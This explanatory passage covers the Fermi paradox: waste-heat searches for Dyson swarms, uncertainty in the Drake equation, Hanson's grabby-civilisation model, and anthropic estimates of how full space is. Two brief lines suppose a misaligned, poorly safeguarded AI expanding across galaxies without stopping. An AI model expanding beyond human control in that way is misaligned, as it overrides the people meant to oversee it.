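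Other galaxies provide a much larger sample. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that if settlement is efficient enough for Fact A to imply an empty Milky Way, then galaxies where technological life arose should be thoroughly settled. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), the search of 100,000 galaxies mentioned earlier, found none in which waste heat could exceed 85% of the starlight and only 50 in which it could exceed half. Those 50 are probably dusty galaxies with intense star formation.

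If none of *N* representative galaxies has some property, we can be 95% confident that the share of all galaxies with that property is below about 3/*N*. For 100,000 galaxies, that limit is 0.003%. Civilisations that use nearly all of their galaxy's light must therefore be very rare, at least in our part of the universe. Civilisations that use less of it are harder to rule out because dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

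Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, tried to lower the limit with 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat and calculated the largest swarm it could contain. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies have room-temperature swarms that absorb at least 21% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours.

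That figure looks much too low. It is 3/*N*, where *N* is the number of galaxies too faint in the infrared to contain such a swarm, about 18,600. A galaxy with one would be too bright to count towards *N*, so the search was bound to find none in that group. The other 1,000 or so galaxies, about 5% of the sample, are bright enough to contain one. Dust may well explain the infrared brightness of all of them, but this method cannot show that it does.

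In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) also object that Huang and colleagues used a standard Milky Way brightness instead of each galaxy's own. They add that the study removed galaxies whose colours suggest a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, although a galaxy full of swarms could have the same colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but find that leaving those galaxies in hardly changes their limits.

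Curtis and colleagues used far fewer galaxies, 129, but measured each in up to 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. They modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together, with and without a swarm. This helps to distinguish a swarm from dust, because dust reddens the light of a galaxy's glowing gas, while a swarm that blocks part of the light from every star dims the galaxy without reddening it. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data and trying to recover them. They could detect swarms that absorbed 4% to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little star formation, but the threshold was about 20% in spirals full of dust and young stars.

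None of the 129 galaxies showed good evidence of a swarm. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight. This is the most convincing limit so far on partial energy capture, although the sample is small. Black holes surrounded by dust can still mimic a swarm. For the nearby galaxy M77, a fit that allowed for a swarm put its share of the starlight at 18%, but this fell to 10%, which is consistent with zero, when the team left out the galaxy's centre.

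These searches can detect only enormous energy use. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer using their method in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, could confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years. The searches would miss a quiet civilisation, as well as one that settled every star in a spiral galaxy but captured only 1% of the light. Very cold swarms would also be hard to distinguish from cold dust.

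### Why large averages can hide an empty galaxy

Hart's conclusion is surprising only to people who expected the galaxy to contain other civilisations. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which Frank Drake devised to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is the number of years those species stay detectable.

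Most users of the Drake equation put a single best guess into each term. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this creates the paradox by treating very uncertain numbers as known. Suppose, for example, that the galaxy has 100 billion stars and a civilisation arises at a star only if two independent steps succeed. For each step, scientists think the chance of success is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 billion.

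| True difficulty of the two steps | Probability | Expected civilisations | Chance of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 for both | 25% | 10 million | about 0 |
| 1 in 100 for one, 1 in 10 billion for the other | 50% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 billion for both | 25% | one billionth | about 100% |

The average number of civilisations is 2.5 million, almost all of which comes from the top row, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 70%. Someone who multiplied the average values would also get 2.5 million, and would wrongly conclude that an empty galaxy was practically impossible.

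Less extreme uncertainty can also make an empty galaxy much more likely. In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, each of nine factors lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using each factor's average gives 100 civilisations and a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty. Taking the uncertainty into account raises that chance to 21%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied this reasoning to the Drake equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random. This gave an average of 53 million civilisations but a 30% chance that *N* is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

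They then chose ranges to reflect current scientific knowledge. Most were fairly wide, such as 100 to 10 billion years for *L*, but the uncertainty about the origin of life was far greater. They took the median rate to be one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average of *N* was 27 million and the median was 0.32. Their model gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

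The result depends mostly on that very wide range for the origin of life. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, there is a 42% chance that life starts on fewer than 1 in 10 billion habitable planets. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude and the same median, the chance is about 2%. Raising the median rate has much less effect, since a median 10 billion times higher with the original range would lower the 42% only to 34%.

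Sandberg and colleagues justify the wide range partly by how little chemists know about the first step from chemistry to life. If life required a long molecule to assemble by chance, the expected wait would grow exponentially with the molecule's length, so small differences in the length needed would change the wait by many orders of magnitude. An unknown chemical process might provide a shortcut, but nobody has shown that one exists. Someone who thinks a shortcut is likely should use a narrower range and will find an empty galaxy more surprising.

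### Updating on the silence

All these probabilities come before any evidence from searches. Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update them on four versions of the Fermi observation, taken one at a time:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
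| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the 2015 infrared search | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars barely changes the odds, because even a galaxy with many thousands of civilisations would probably have none that close. The infrared search changes them more, even though the calculation assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are impossible and gives each civilisation only a 1% chance of becoming one.

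The last row has by far the largest effect and rests on the most disputed assumption. It treats settlement as permanent, as Hart did, but the simulations by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues show how a settled galaxy might still leave Earth empty. Sandberg and colleagues themselves say that settlement fits poorly into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady balance between new civilisations and old ones dying out. They also give a formula for cases where we would systematically fail to see others even if they existed. Combined with their published results, the formula implies that a 10% chance of such a failure would lower the 99.6% to about 90%, and a 50% chance would lower it to about 67%.

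Other objections concern the starting probabilities. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong correlations between the factors can change this kind of argument. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found modest effects. A more fundamental objection is that their update doesn't count our own existence as evidence. In a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook starts from a similar prior but concludes under SIA that other expanding civilisations almost certainly lie within our future reach.

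The silence also bears on humanity's prospects. Hanson warned in *The Great Filter* that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our chances probably are from here. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the silence mostly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. The median for that factor falls from 0.64 to as little as 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays close to a million years. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This is compatible with Hanson's warning, which applies if the early steps were easy. If biologists reduced the uncertainty about those steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, the silence could again be a bad sign for our future.

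Even if the Milky Way has no other civilisation now, others may compete with us for space. *N* counts the civilisations that exist at one time, but a colonisation model depends on the rate at which they appear, which is *N*/*L*, where *L* is how long a civilisation stays detectable. If *L* is a million years, about 10,000 times as many civilisations appear over 10 billion years as exist at any one moment. A galaxy that is empty today could therefore have produced many civilisations in the past and could produce many more.

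## Hanson and co-authors: expanding civilisations as a deadline for late arrivals

If civilisations keep appearing in many galaxies, a model has to track when each one starts and how much space it has taken since. Physicists already had equations for how bubbles of a new phase of matter form at random places in the early universe, then grow and merge until they fill it. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, applied these equations to life. Hanson and colleagues based their 2021 "grabby" model on the same picture and used it to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

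### Spheres that fill space

Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, assumes that expanding civilisations start at random places and spread in all directions at a constant speed *v*. He also assumes that technology matures quickly, so a latecomer can never take space from an earlier civilisation. The number of expanding civilisations that start per unit of comoving volume per year is *f*(*t*).

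To find how much space is still empty at time *t*, pick any point. A civilisation that started at an earlier time *t*′ has reached the point if it started inside a surrounding sphere of volume

*V*(*t*′, *t*) = (4π/3) [∫ *v* d*t*″ / *a*(*t*″)]³

where the integral runs from *t*′ to *t*. In a short interval d*t*′, the chance that a civilisation starts inside this sphere is *f*(*t*′)*V*(*t*′, *t*)d*t*′, and the chance that none does is 1 minus that. Civilisations start independently, so the chance that the point has escaped all of them is the product of these factors over every earlier interval. Multiplying many factors that are each just below 1 gives an exponential:

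*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′]

with the integral running from the Big Bang to *t*. This is the chance that any one point is still empty, so it is also the empty share of space. Kipping uses the same formula for galaxies, with an extra term for civilisations that start in the galaxy itself.

The derivation counts some civilisations that could never exist, because they would start in space that another civilisation already holds. This does not affect the answer if all civilisations expand at the same speed, since a front that starts inside an occupied region can never overtake its edge. If speeds differ, a fast front could overtake a slow one from inside, so Olson has to solve a more complicated set of equations numerically.

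In Olson's standard case, one expanding civilisation starts per billion years in every 100 cubes of space, each a billion light years on a side. Those 100 cubes hold roughly 200 million galaxies. Each civilisation spreads at half the speed of light and takes 100 million years to transform each place its probes reach. Early starters take most of the space. A civilisation that started 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have covered about 270 cubes by now, while one that started 2 billion years ago would have covered about 5. Olson finds that 88% of space is full today. The empty 12% equals e^(−2.1), which means an average of 2.1 civilisations would have reached each point if none had blocked another.

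Halving the appearance rate halves the exponent and leaves 35% of space empty. Halving the speed divides the exponent by eight and leaves 77% empty.

In the standard case, a civilisation that starts today ends up with an average of 0.31 cubes, or some 600,000 galaxies. If it were alone and kept up the same speed, it could reach about 2,500 cubes. Competition leaves it with about one part in 8,000 of what Armstrong and Sandberg or Ord would allow it at that speed. Very early civilisations get hundreds of times more than one that starts now. But Olson chose the appearance rate because it gave convenient timescales, not as an estimate.

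### Three parameters and the evidence for each

Hanson and colleagues kept the growing spheres but replaced Olson's appearance curve with the hard-steps power law. In their model, the chance that a grabby civilisation has started in a small region by time *t* is

(*t*/*k*)ⁿ

unless another civilisation gets there first. The constant *k* sets how common they are, the power *n* sets how steeply their numbers rise with time, and a third parameter, *s*, is the speed at which they all expand.

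The power *n* is estimated from Earth's history. If *e* hard steps have occurred in a habitable window of 5.4 billion years, the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one should both be 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion years left before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which gives *e* = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *e* = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value for *n* and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Two gaps are limited evidence for this range, and the estimate also depends on when Earth becomes uninhabitable. As Mills and colleagues recount, Carter originally proposed only one or two hard steps because he expected the biosphere to last another 5 billion years.

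Hanson and colleagues estimate the constant *k* from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of starting a grabby civilisation within about 10 million years, and that nothing about our place or time is unusual for such a start. They can then treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, even if our descendants never expand. They compare this to someone on an unfamiliar planet who senses that they could jump 1.3 metres, which is evidence of weak gravity even if they never jump.

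The speed estimate comes from the absence of visibly transformed regions in the sky. We would usually see slow expanders long before they arrived, so if much of space is already taken, the expanders must be fast.

Hanson and colleagues simulate the model by scattering 100 million possible starts at random through a box whose opposite faces connect, so it has no edges. The start times follow the power law. Working from the earliest start to the latest, they delete every one that a surviving civilisation would already have reached. Changing *s* only rescales distances, and changing *k* rescales times and distances together, so one set of runs for each value of *n* covers every case. To convert the results to years, they pick a random survivor that sees no others to represent humanity and set its date to 13.8 billion years.

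The box uses comoving distance and a time coordinate that advances more slowly as the universe grows. Hanson and colleagues approximate the growth of the universe as *t*^(2/3), which turns a power of 6 in ordinary time into 18 in the simulation. *t*^0.9 fits the first 20 billion years better and would have roughly the same effect as tripling *n*. They chose *t*^(2/3) because it gives less extreme results.

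### Why humanity looks early

Humans seem to have appeared early, even though we appeared well after star formation peaked. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, and if advanced life requires several hard steps, it is much more likely to arise on planets that stay habitable for a long time. Suppose a planet is habitable for 100 billion years and life there must complete six hard steps. If it completes all six, the chance that it does so in the first 5 billion years is (5/100)⁶, or 1 in 64 million.

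Hanson and colleagues combine planets of all ages to find the rate at which advanced life would appear at date *t* if no civilisation ever got in another's way:

α(*t*) ∝ ∫ (*t* − *b*)^(*n*−1) ρ(*b*) [*H*(*L*) − *H*(*t* − *b*)] d*b*

Here *b* is the date when a star formed, so *t* − *b* is its age. The first factor is the rate at which planets of that age complete their last hard step. The second, ρ(*b*), is the number of suitable stars that formed then. The bracket is the share of planets still habitable at that age, where *H* is the distribution of habitable lifetimes and *L* is the longest lifetime allowed.

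Their abstract concludes that over 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless *n* is under 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. The more detailed results show a weaker effect when habitable lifetimes are short:

| Hard steps (*n*) | Longest habitable lifetime (billion years) | Share of advanced life that appears by today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | up to 10.6% |
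| 3 | 15 | up to 10% |
| 2 | 20 | up to 12.4% |
| 2 or more | over 1,000 | under 1% |

A tight limit on planet lifetimes can therefore avoid the 99% figure even with six hard steps, but humanity would still be in roughly the earliest tenth.

One possible explanation for our early date is that planets around small, long-lived stars are poor homes for life. Many of them keep one side permanently facing their star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that the power law is so steep that this explanation works only if small stars are almost entirely lifeless. These problems also matter most if advanced life has to follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would be much less serious.

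Their own explanation is that grabby civilisations set a deadline. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, most of the advanced life in the calculation will never appear, because they will already occupy the planets where it would have evolved. Any civilisation that finds the space around it empty must have arisen before the deadline, and humanity is not especially early compared with others that did. This explanation works however life evolves on other planets.

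The puzzle arises only if we expect our date to be typical of all the advanced life that would otherwise appear, an expectation close to the self-sampling assumption. Cook also reported failing to replicate part of the analysis, and Hanson has responded.

### Neighbours, meetings and quiet civilisations

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations hold 40% to 50% of the universe today. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which Hanson and colleagues summarise as about one such civilisation per million galaxies. If our descendants expanded, they would meet another grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

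The table gives the middle half of the results for two versions of the model.

| | *n* = 6, half light speed | *n* = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start date (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time from start to first meeting (billion years) | 0.49 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| Time from start until another is visible (billion years) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.43 |
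| Share of space still empty at the start | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

In the slower version, at least three quarters of new civilisations can already see another when they start, so humanity's empty sky would be unusual. The deadline makes humanity's date much less surprising, but humanity would still be earlier than most grabby civilisations, because those that see nobody tend to be early.

The estimate that others hold nearly half of space comes from treating humanity as a typical new grabby civilisation, not from any sighting. In the model, such civilisations can start only while space is filling up, and at the average start a third to a half of it is already taken, whatever the value of *k*. Someone who thinks humanity might be the first of its kind for billions of light years, or who gives it no chance of expanding, has much less reason to accept the estimate.

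The model also limits how many quiet civilisations we should expect. Suppose that 1 in *R* technological civilisations becomes grabby, while the rest stay quiet or die out. With *n* = 6, expansion at nearly light speed and quiet civilisations that last a million years, Hanson and colleagues find how large *R* must be before we should expect even one other:

| Where the other civilisation would be | *R* needed |
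|---|---|
| Anywhere, active at a time whose light reaches us now | over 1,000 |
| In the Milky Way at any time so far | over 10,000 |
| In the Milky Way now | over 10 million |

A rough calculation shows where the middle figure comes from. The Milky Way has about 1,000 times as many stars as an average galaxy, so one grabby civilisation per 10 million average galaxies means one per 10,000 galaxies like ours. An average of one quiet civilisation in each of those 10,000 galaxies requires about 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the required ratios are four or eight times smaller.

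If humanity is typical, its chance of becoming grabby is 1 in *R*. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median estimate of that chance was 40%, which gives an *R* of about 2.5. At that value, the expected number of other civilisations in the Milky Way's whole history is about 1/4,000. Hanson and colleagues conclude that people who are optimistic about humanity's long-term future should be pessimistic about finding quiet aliens nearby. In this calculation, a misaligned AI that kept expanding would count as a grabby civilisation, so a high *R* would require nearly every civilisation to avoid both expanding itself and creating an AI that does.

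### Why fast expanders are rarely visible

If a civilisation starts a billion light years away, and we ignore the expansion of space, its light reaches Earth after a billion years. Settlers moving at half the speed of light arrive a billion years after the light, so people on Earth have that long to see them coming. The warning shrinks to about 111 million years at 90% of light speed, and to about 10 million at 99%. An observer who looks at a random time before the settlers arrive is unlikely to fall within such a short window.

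*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) gives formulas for this effect. Let *M* be the average number of expanding civilisations that started early enough and close enough for their light to have reached us. If *v* is their speed as a fraction of light speed, an average of *Mv*³ would have arrived by now, and the chance that none has is e^(−*Mv*³). The other *M*(1 − *v*³) would be visible but still on their way, so an observer in empty space would see none with probability e^(−*M*(1−*v*³)).

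If half of space is already taken, *Mv*³ is 0.69, and these formulas give the following results for an observer in the other half:

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Average number visible | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18 | 1 in 67 million |
| 50% | 4.9 | 0.8% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Hanson and colleagues get a similar pattern by comparing how many simulated civilisations see others when they start. Expansion speeds below about a third of light speed fit very badly with the fact that we see no other civilisations, and they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed. Most visible territories would look much larger than the full Moon, so they don't expect telescopes to have missed any for being too small.

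This conclusion about speed depends on how much space expanders have taken. If they held only 1% of it, an observer elsewhere would have a 93% chance of seeing none, even if the expanders moved at half the speed of light. The sky could look empty because expanders are fast or because there are very few of them. Hanson and colleagues rule out the second explanation by treating our date as typical.

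The warning is even shorter if civilisations take time to build anything visible. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes travel at 94% of light speed and each place takes 800 million years to transform after they pass. The universe is 98.8% full today, but the transformed regions are visible from only 2.5% of the space that remains. The visible edge can advance faster than light for a while without anything travelling faster than light, because each place transforms a set time after the probes pass, and the expansion of space meanwhile stretches the distances between places. In such a universe, finding nothing with telescopes would be very weak evidence that nobody is coming.

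### Doubts about hard steps

Mills and colleagues question the evidence that any hard steps occurred. John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that a hard step should have happened only once in the history of life. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are a poor candidate. But an event can look unique because the other lineages that achieved it died out. Barrow and Tipler tried to exclude such cases by requiring that many genes code for the trait, because they thought such a trait would leave traces in any surviving descendants. Mills and colleagues argue that the proposed steps may seem to have happened only once for reasons other than improbability, and that slow changes in Earth's environment could explain their timing.

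Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills and colleagues have since published one, but the grabby model can already include environmental delays as well as hard steps. Hanson and colleagues also think it plausible that some hard steps occurred before life reached Earth, because even the simplest known life is so complex.

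These replies work only if some hard steps remain. If there are none, and planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to become fit for people, civilisations should appear about that long after their stars form. Star formation peaked about 4 billion years after the Big Bang, so the appearance of new civilisations would have peaked at around 8.5 billion years, making humanity rather late. If explosions made most early stars unsuitable and the peak for habitable stars came at 12 billion years, as Hanson and colleagues assume, humanity would be somewhat early. There is little need for a deadline in either case.

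Removing the hard steps would make the empty sky harder to explain, because civilisations could be very common. If each galaxy like ours had produced a million civilisations, and only one such galaxy in 10,000 had produced one that expanded, then only 1 civilisation in 10 billion would have expanded. The main obstacle to expansion would then come after our stage of development.

The growing spheres and the effect of speed on visibility do not depend on hard steps, since Olson derived both using an appearance curve based on planet formation and a delay for evolution. He warned that simple changes to this curve could greatly alter how full the universe is today, but the conclusions of his follow-up paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), were fairly robust to substantial changes in the appearance rate.

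### Doubts about a single speed

Olson argues that unrelated civilisations would all expand at about the same speed, because physics allows little variation. He considers 20% of light speed already practical for small spacecraft, but the difficulty rises steeply as a craft approaches light speed, so advanced civilisations should run into much the same practical limit. Stops to build new probes make little difference, because the journeys between galaxies take so much longer. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* still lists the assumption of uniform behaviour among the limitations of its analysis.

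Hanson and colleagues add that competition within each civilisation would favour the fastest settlers. In their model, settlers stop often and regain full speed after each stop, like the craft in Ord's shorter trips, so the expansion of space does not slow the frontier.

Even if speeds vary, the fast expanders tend to get most of the space. Because of the cube law, civilisations expanding at 1% of light speed would have to be 125,000 times as common as those at 50% to fill space equally quickly. Olson simulated a case where the slow expanders were 100,000 times as common. They competed with the fast ones on similar terms, but soon became visible from almost everywhere. Our empty sky is therefore stronger evidence against large numbers of slow expanders than against a few fast ones.

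Hanson and colleagues concede that real expansion speeds might vary with the resources and obstacles along the way, but they left this out because we have no data to estimate the extra parameters. The "more than half of light speed" result is best read as describing whichever civilisations fill most of the space.

### Doubts about whether anyone expands

Many civilisations might prefer to stay at home. The grabby model allows for this through *R*, and Olson points out that his equations work better when expanders are rare, because each then has room to grow into a very large sphere. Both models still require some civilisations to expand. Olson argues that a single launch of a self-copying probe is enough for this, whereas a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it refrains. He suggests that the launch could even be unintentional, because a self-improving AI with a crude goal and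 no adequate safeguards might have no reason to stop at the edge of its home galaxy.

The assumption that expansion never ends is harder to defend. In the grabby model, civilisations last until another displaces them, whereas the settlements simulated by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues can die and leave gaps. Hanson and colleagues reply that local failures rarely stop a spread over very wide areas unless something coordinates those failures. They cite the spread of species, diseases and inventions, but all these examples come from one planet. They also say that natural selection among settlers makes the settlers' original motives mostly irrelevant. Hanson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that future models should let parts of a civilisation stop expanding or die.

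Civilisations might also expand without looking any different from empty space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the grabby parameters would then mainly limit the number of expanding civilisations and reveal little about how visible they are. Hanson and colleagues partly agree. They say that if the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed from afar, though we would still notice being inside a transformed region, the empty sky no longer constrains expansion speed but the rest of their model applies.

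*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a different concern. A universe that is mostly full but empty in our own region seems to conflict with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. However, a territory of 10 million galaxies would be only about 2 billion light years across, so the universe could still look much the same when averaged over larger regions. In the model, humans are in a gap because nobody like us could arise anywhere else.

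In the same paper, Hanson and colleagues count it as a strength of the model that searches of distant galaxies could test it. They predict that if the changes are subtle, astronomers would find the edges of these territories as long circular arcs across the sky.

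## Counting observers like us: Finnveden, and Olson and Ord

Hanson and colleagues estimated how common expanding civilisations are by treating humanity's date as typical. The self-indication assumption (SIA) offers another way to estimate this. It gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers with our evidence, namely that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in a region nobody has settled. If civilisations arise more often, more observers reach our stage. But if a fixed share of civilisations expand, space also fills faster, and at high enough rates hardly any unsettled regions remain where observers like us could appear.

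### Where the two effects balance

Let *X* be the average number of expanding civilisations that would have reached a typical point by now if none had blocked another. The empty share of space is e^(−*X*), as before. The rate at which civilisations arise is proportional to *X*, so the number of observers who find themselves in empty space today is proportional to

*X*e^(−*X*)

The slope of this curve is (1 − *X*)e^(−*X*), which is zero when *X* is 1.

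| *X* | Share of space still empty | Observers like us, compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

Olson did this calculation in 2020 with an appearance curve based on planet formation. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the peak in his figures is about one new expanding civilisation per billion years in every 160 cubes of space, each a billion light years on a side.

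He assumed no prior knowledge of how common expanding civilisations are, so his prior gives every factor of ten the same probability. SIA then makes the probability of each factor of ten proportional to *X*e^(−*X*), so the last column of the table also shows how plausible each value of *X* is. About 99% of the probability lies between *X* = 0.005 and *X* = 5.3, a range of three factors of ten, even if the prior covered hundreds. The share of space already taken is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Its average is 50%, close to the 40% to 50% that Hanson and colleagues found by different reasoning.

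Olson finds that if civilisations expand at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, we should expect to see 1/*v*³ − 1 of them on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *v*³. At half the speed of light, the average is seven and the chance is 87.5%. At 90% of light speed, the average is 0.37 and the chance is 27%.

Even a perfect search that found nobody would not imply that space will stay empty. Under Olson's formula, we should still expect civilisations to settle about 95% of the universe eventually if they expand at half the speed of light, but only about 14% if they expand at a tenth of it. Unlike the results about the present, these figures depend on how many planets form in the future.

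### How much space Earth would get

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) uses the same balance to estimate how much of the reachable universe would still be empty when settlers from Earth arrived. The main unknown is *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able and willing to travel between galaxies. Finnveden breaks *f* into three factors.

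For the chance that life begins, Finnveden uses Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's very wide distribution, but lowers its median from one origin of life per planet to one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. This biases the prior against his conclusion that civilisations are common. He puts the chance that life leads to a civilisation between 1 in 1,000 and 1, and the chance that a civilisation expands between 1 in 10,000 and 1, treating every factor of ten in each range as equally likely.

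The calculation assumes that settlers travel at 80% of light speed and stop every 300 million years to regain their speed. It also assumes that civilisations typically appear 4.55 billion years after their planets form, with a standard deviation of a billion years. Settlers from about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets could then have reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none did is about e^(−1.74 × 10¹⁶ *f*).

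Finnveden then weights each possibility by the number of copies of us it would contain. This number is proportional to the chances of life and civilisation, but not to the chance of expansion, because what civilisations do later doesn't change how many reach our stage. The resulting distribution peaks at *f* = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and has a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying these by the number of planets gives 0.97 and 0.68, close to the 1 and 0.69 from the simple formula above, so Finnveden's detailed prior hardly matters. Raising the median rate at which life begins by 100 orders of magnitude only moves the median of *f* to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

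To find out what this means for Earth, Finnveden simulates a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, using 100,000 random points to represent its roughly 400 billion galaxies. The simulation runs from the Big Bang until the universe is 60 billion years old. At each step, any empty point may produce an expanding civilisation, which claims every point it reaches first. The simulation leaves out any civilisation that would already have reached Earth. Finnveden then compares the date each point is settled with the date settlers leaving Earth now would reach it.

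At the median value of *f*, Earth's settlers would be first to only 0.5% of the space they could reach. The average over all values is higher, at about 5%, because Earth gets a large share in some of the less crowded scenarios.

In Finnveden's simulation, if no settlers came from Earth, other civilisations would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and 36% would stay empty. Some later accounts say 30% would stay empty, because Finnveden's opening summary rounds the split to 70% and 30%. The 64% is an estimate of the recovery fraction, the share of what Earth's civilisation would have held that others would take if Earth produced no expanding civilisation.

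Changing the assumptions moves this figure less than one might expect:

| Assumption | Share others would take |
|---|---|
| Base case | 64% |
| Planets form earlier and civilisations evolve faster | 49% |
| Probes never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Civilisations are visible from afar and expand at half light speed | 56% |
| Civilisations evolve faster | 60% |
| Civilisations evolve more slowly | 73% |
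| Planets form later and civilisations evolve more slowly | 81% |

Changing the expansion speed alone makes no difference if probes keep regaining that speed. Settlers ten times as fast could have reached us from 1,000 times the volume, so our empty surroundings would imply a value of *f* 1,000 times lower. But each civilisation could also reach 1,000 times as much space, which cancels the effect of the lower *f*.

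The timing of planet formation matters most, and it also affects how the cases are weighted. Finnveden gives the 81% case about 7.5 times the weight of the base case, and the base case about six times the weight of one where planets form early. This is because later formation leaves more space for civilisations that appear when we did. If the 49%, 64% and 81% cases were equally likely beforehand, these weights would give an average of about 78%. In a discussion of the post, Finnveden had little confidence in the exact distribution of *f*, but thought it plausible that others would take between 30% and 95%.

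All these figures apply only if expansion between galaxies is feasible. Finnveden excluded worlds where fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilisations expand, reasoning that humanity could have little influence on the distant future in such a world. This exclusion makes sense for someone deciding what to do, but it removes the worlds that SIA favours most.

### Lower odds of expanding and lower speeds

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, kept those worlds in. They call the rate at which civilisations reach our stage *γ*, and the fraction of these that go on to expand *q*. The number of observers like us is then proportional to

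*γ*e^(−*γqv*³*s*)

where *s* is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. They again give every factor of ten in *γ* the same prior probability. Averaging over *γ* leaves 1/(*qv*³*s*), so SIA changes anyone's prior for *q* and *v* as follows:

*P*(*q*) → *P*(*q*)/*q* and *P*(*v*) → *P*(*v*)/*v*³

with both rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If *q* is 100 times smaller, 100 times as many civilisations can reach our stage before expanders fill the same amount of space.

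Suppose someone thinks *q* is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%. SIA favours the lower value by 100 to 1, so the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours expands falls from about 25% to about 1%. The size of the drop depends on how uncertain the person was, and someone already sure of *q* would not change their estimate. The boost to low values stops growing once *q* is so small that even the highest possible value of *γ* would leave most of space empty.

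Olson and Ord show that if *q* is the product of several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving until the technology exists and the chance of then using it, the same formula applies to each. So we cannot assume that *q* is low only because most civilisations choose to stay at home. A person who thought the chance of survival was equally likely to be 90% or 30% would have to lower their average estimate from 60% to 45%. This applies only to dangers that every civilisation faces, so it would not raise the estimated risk from a danger peculiar to Earth.

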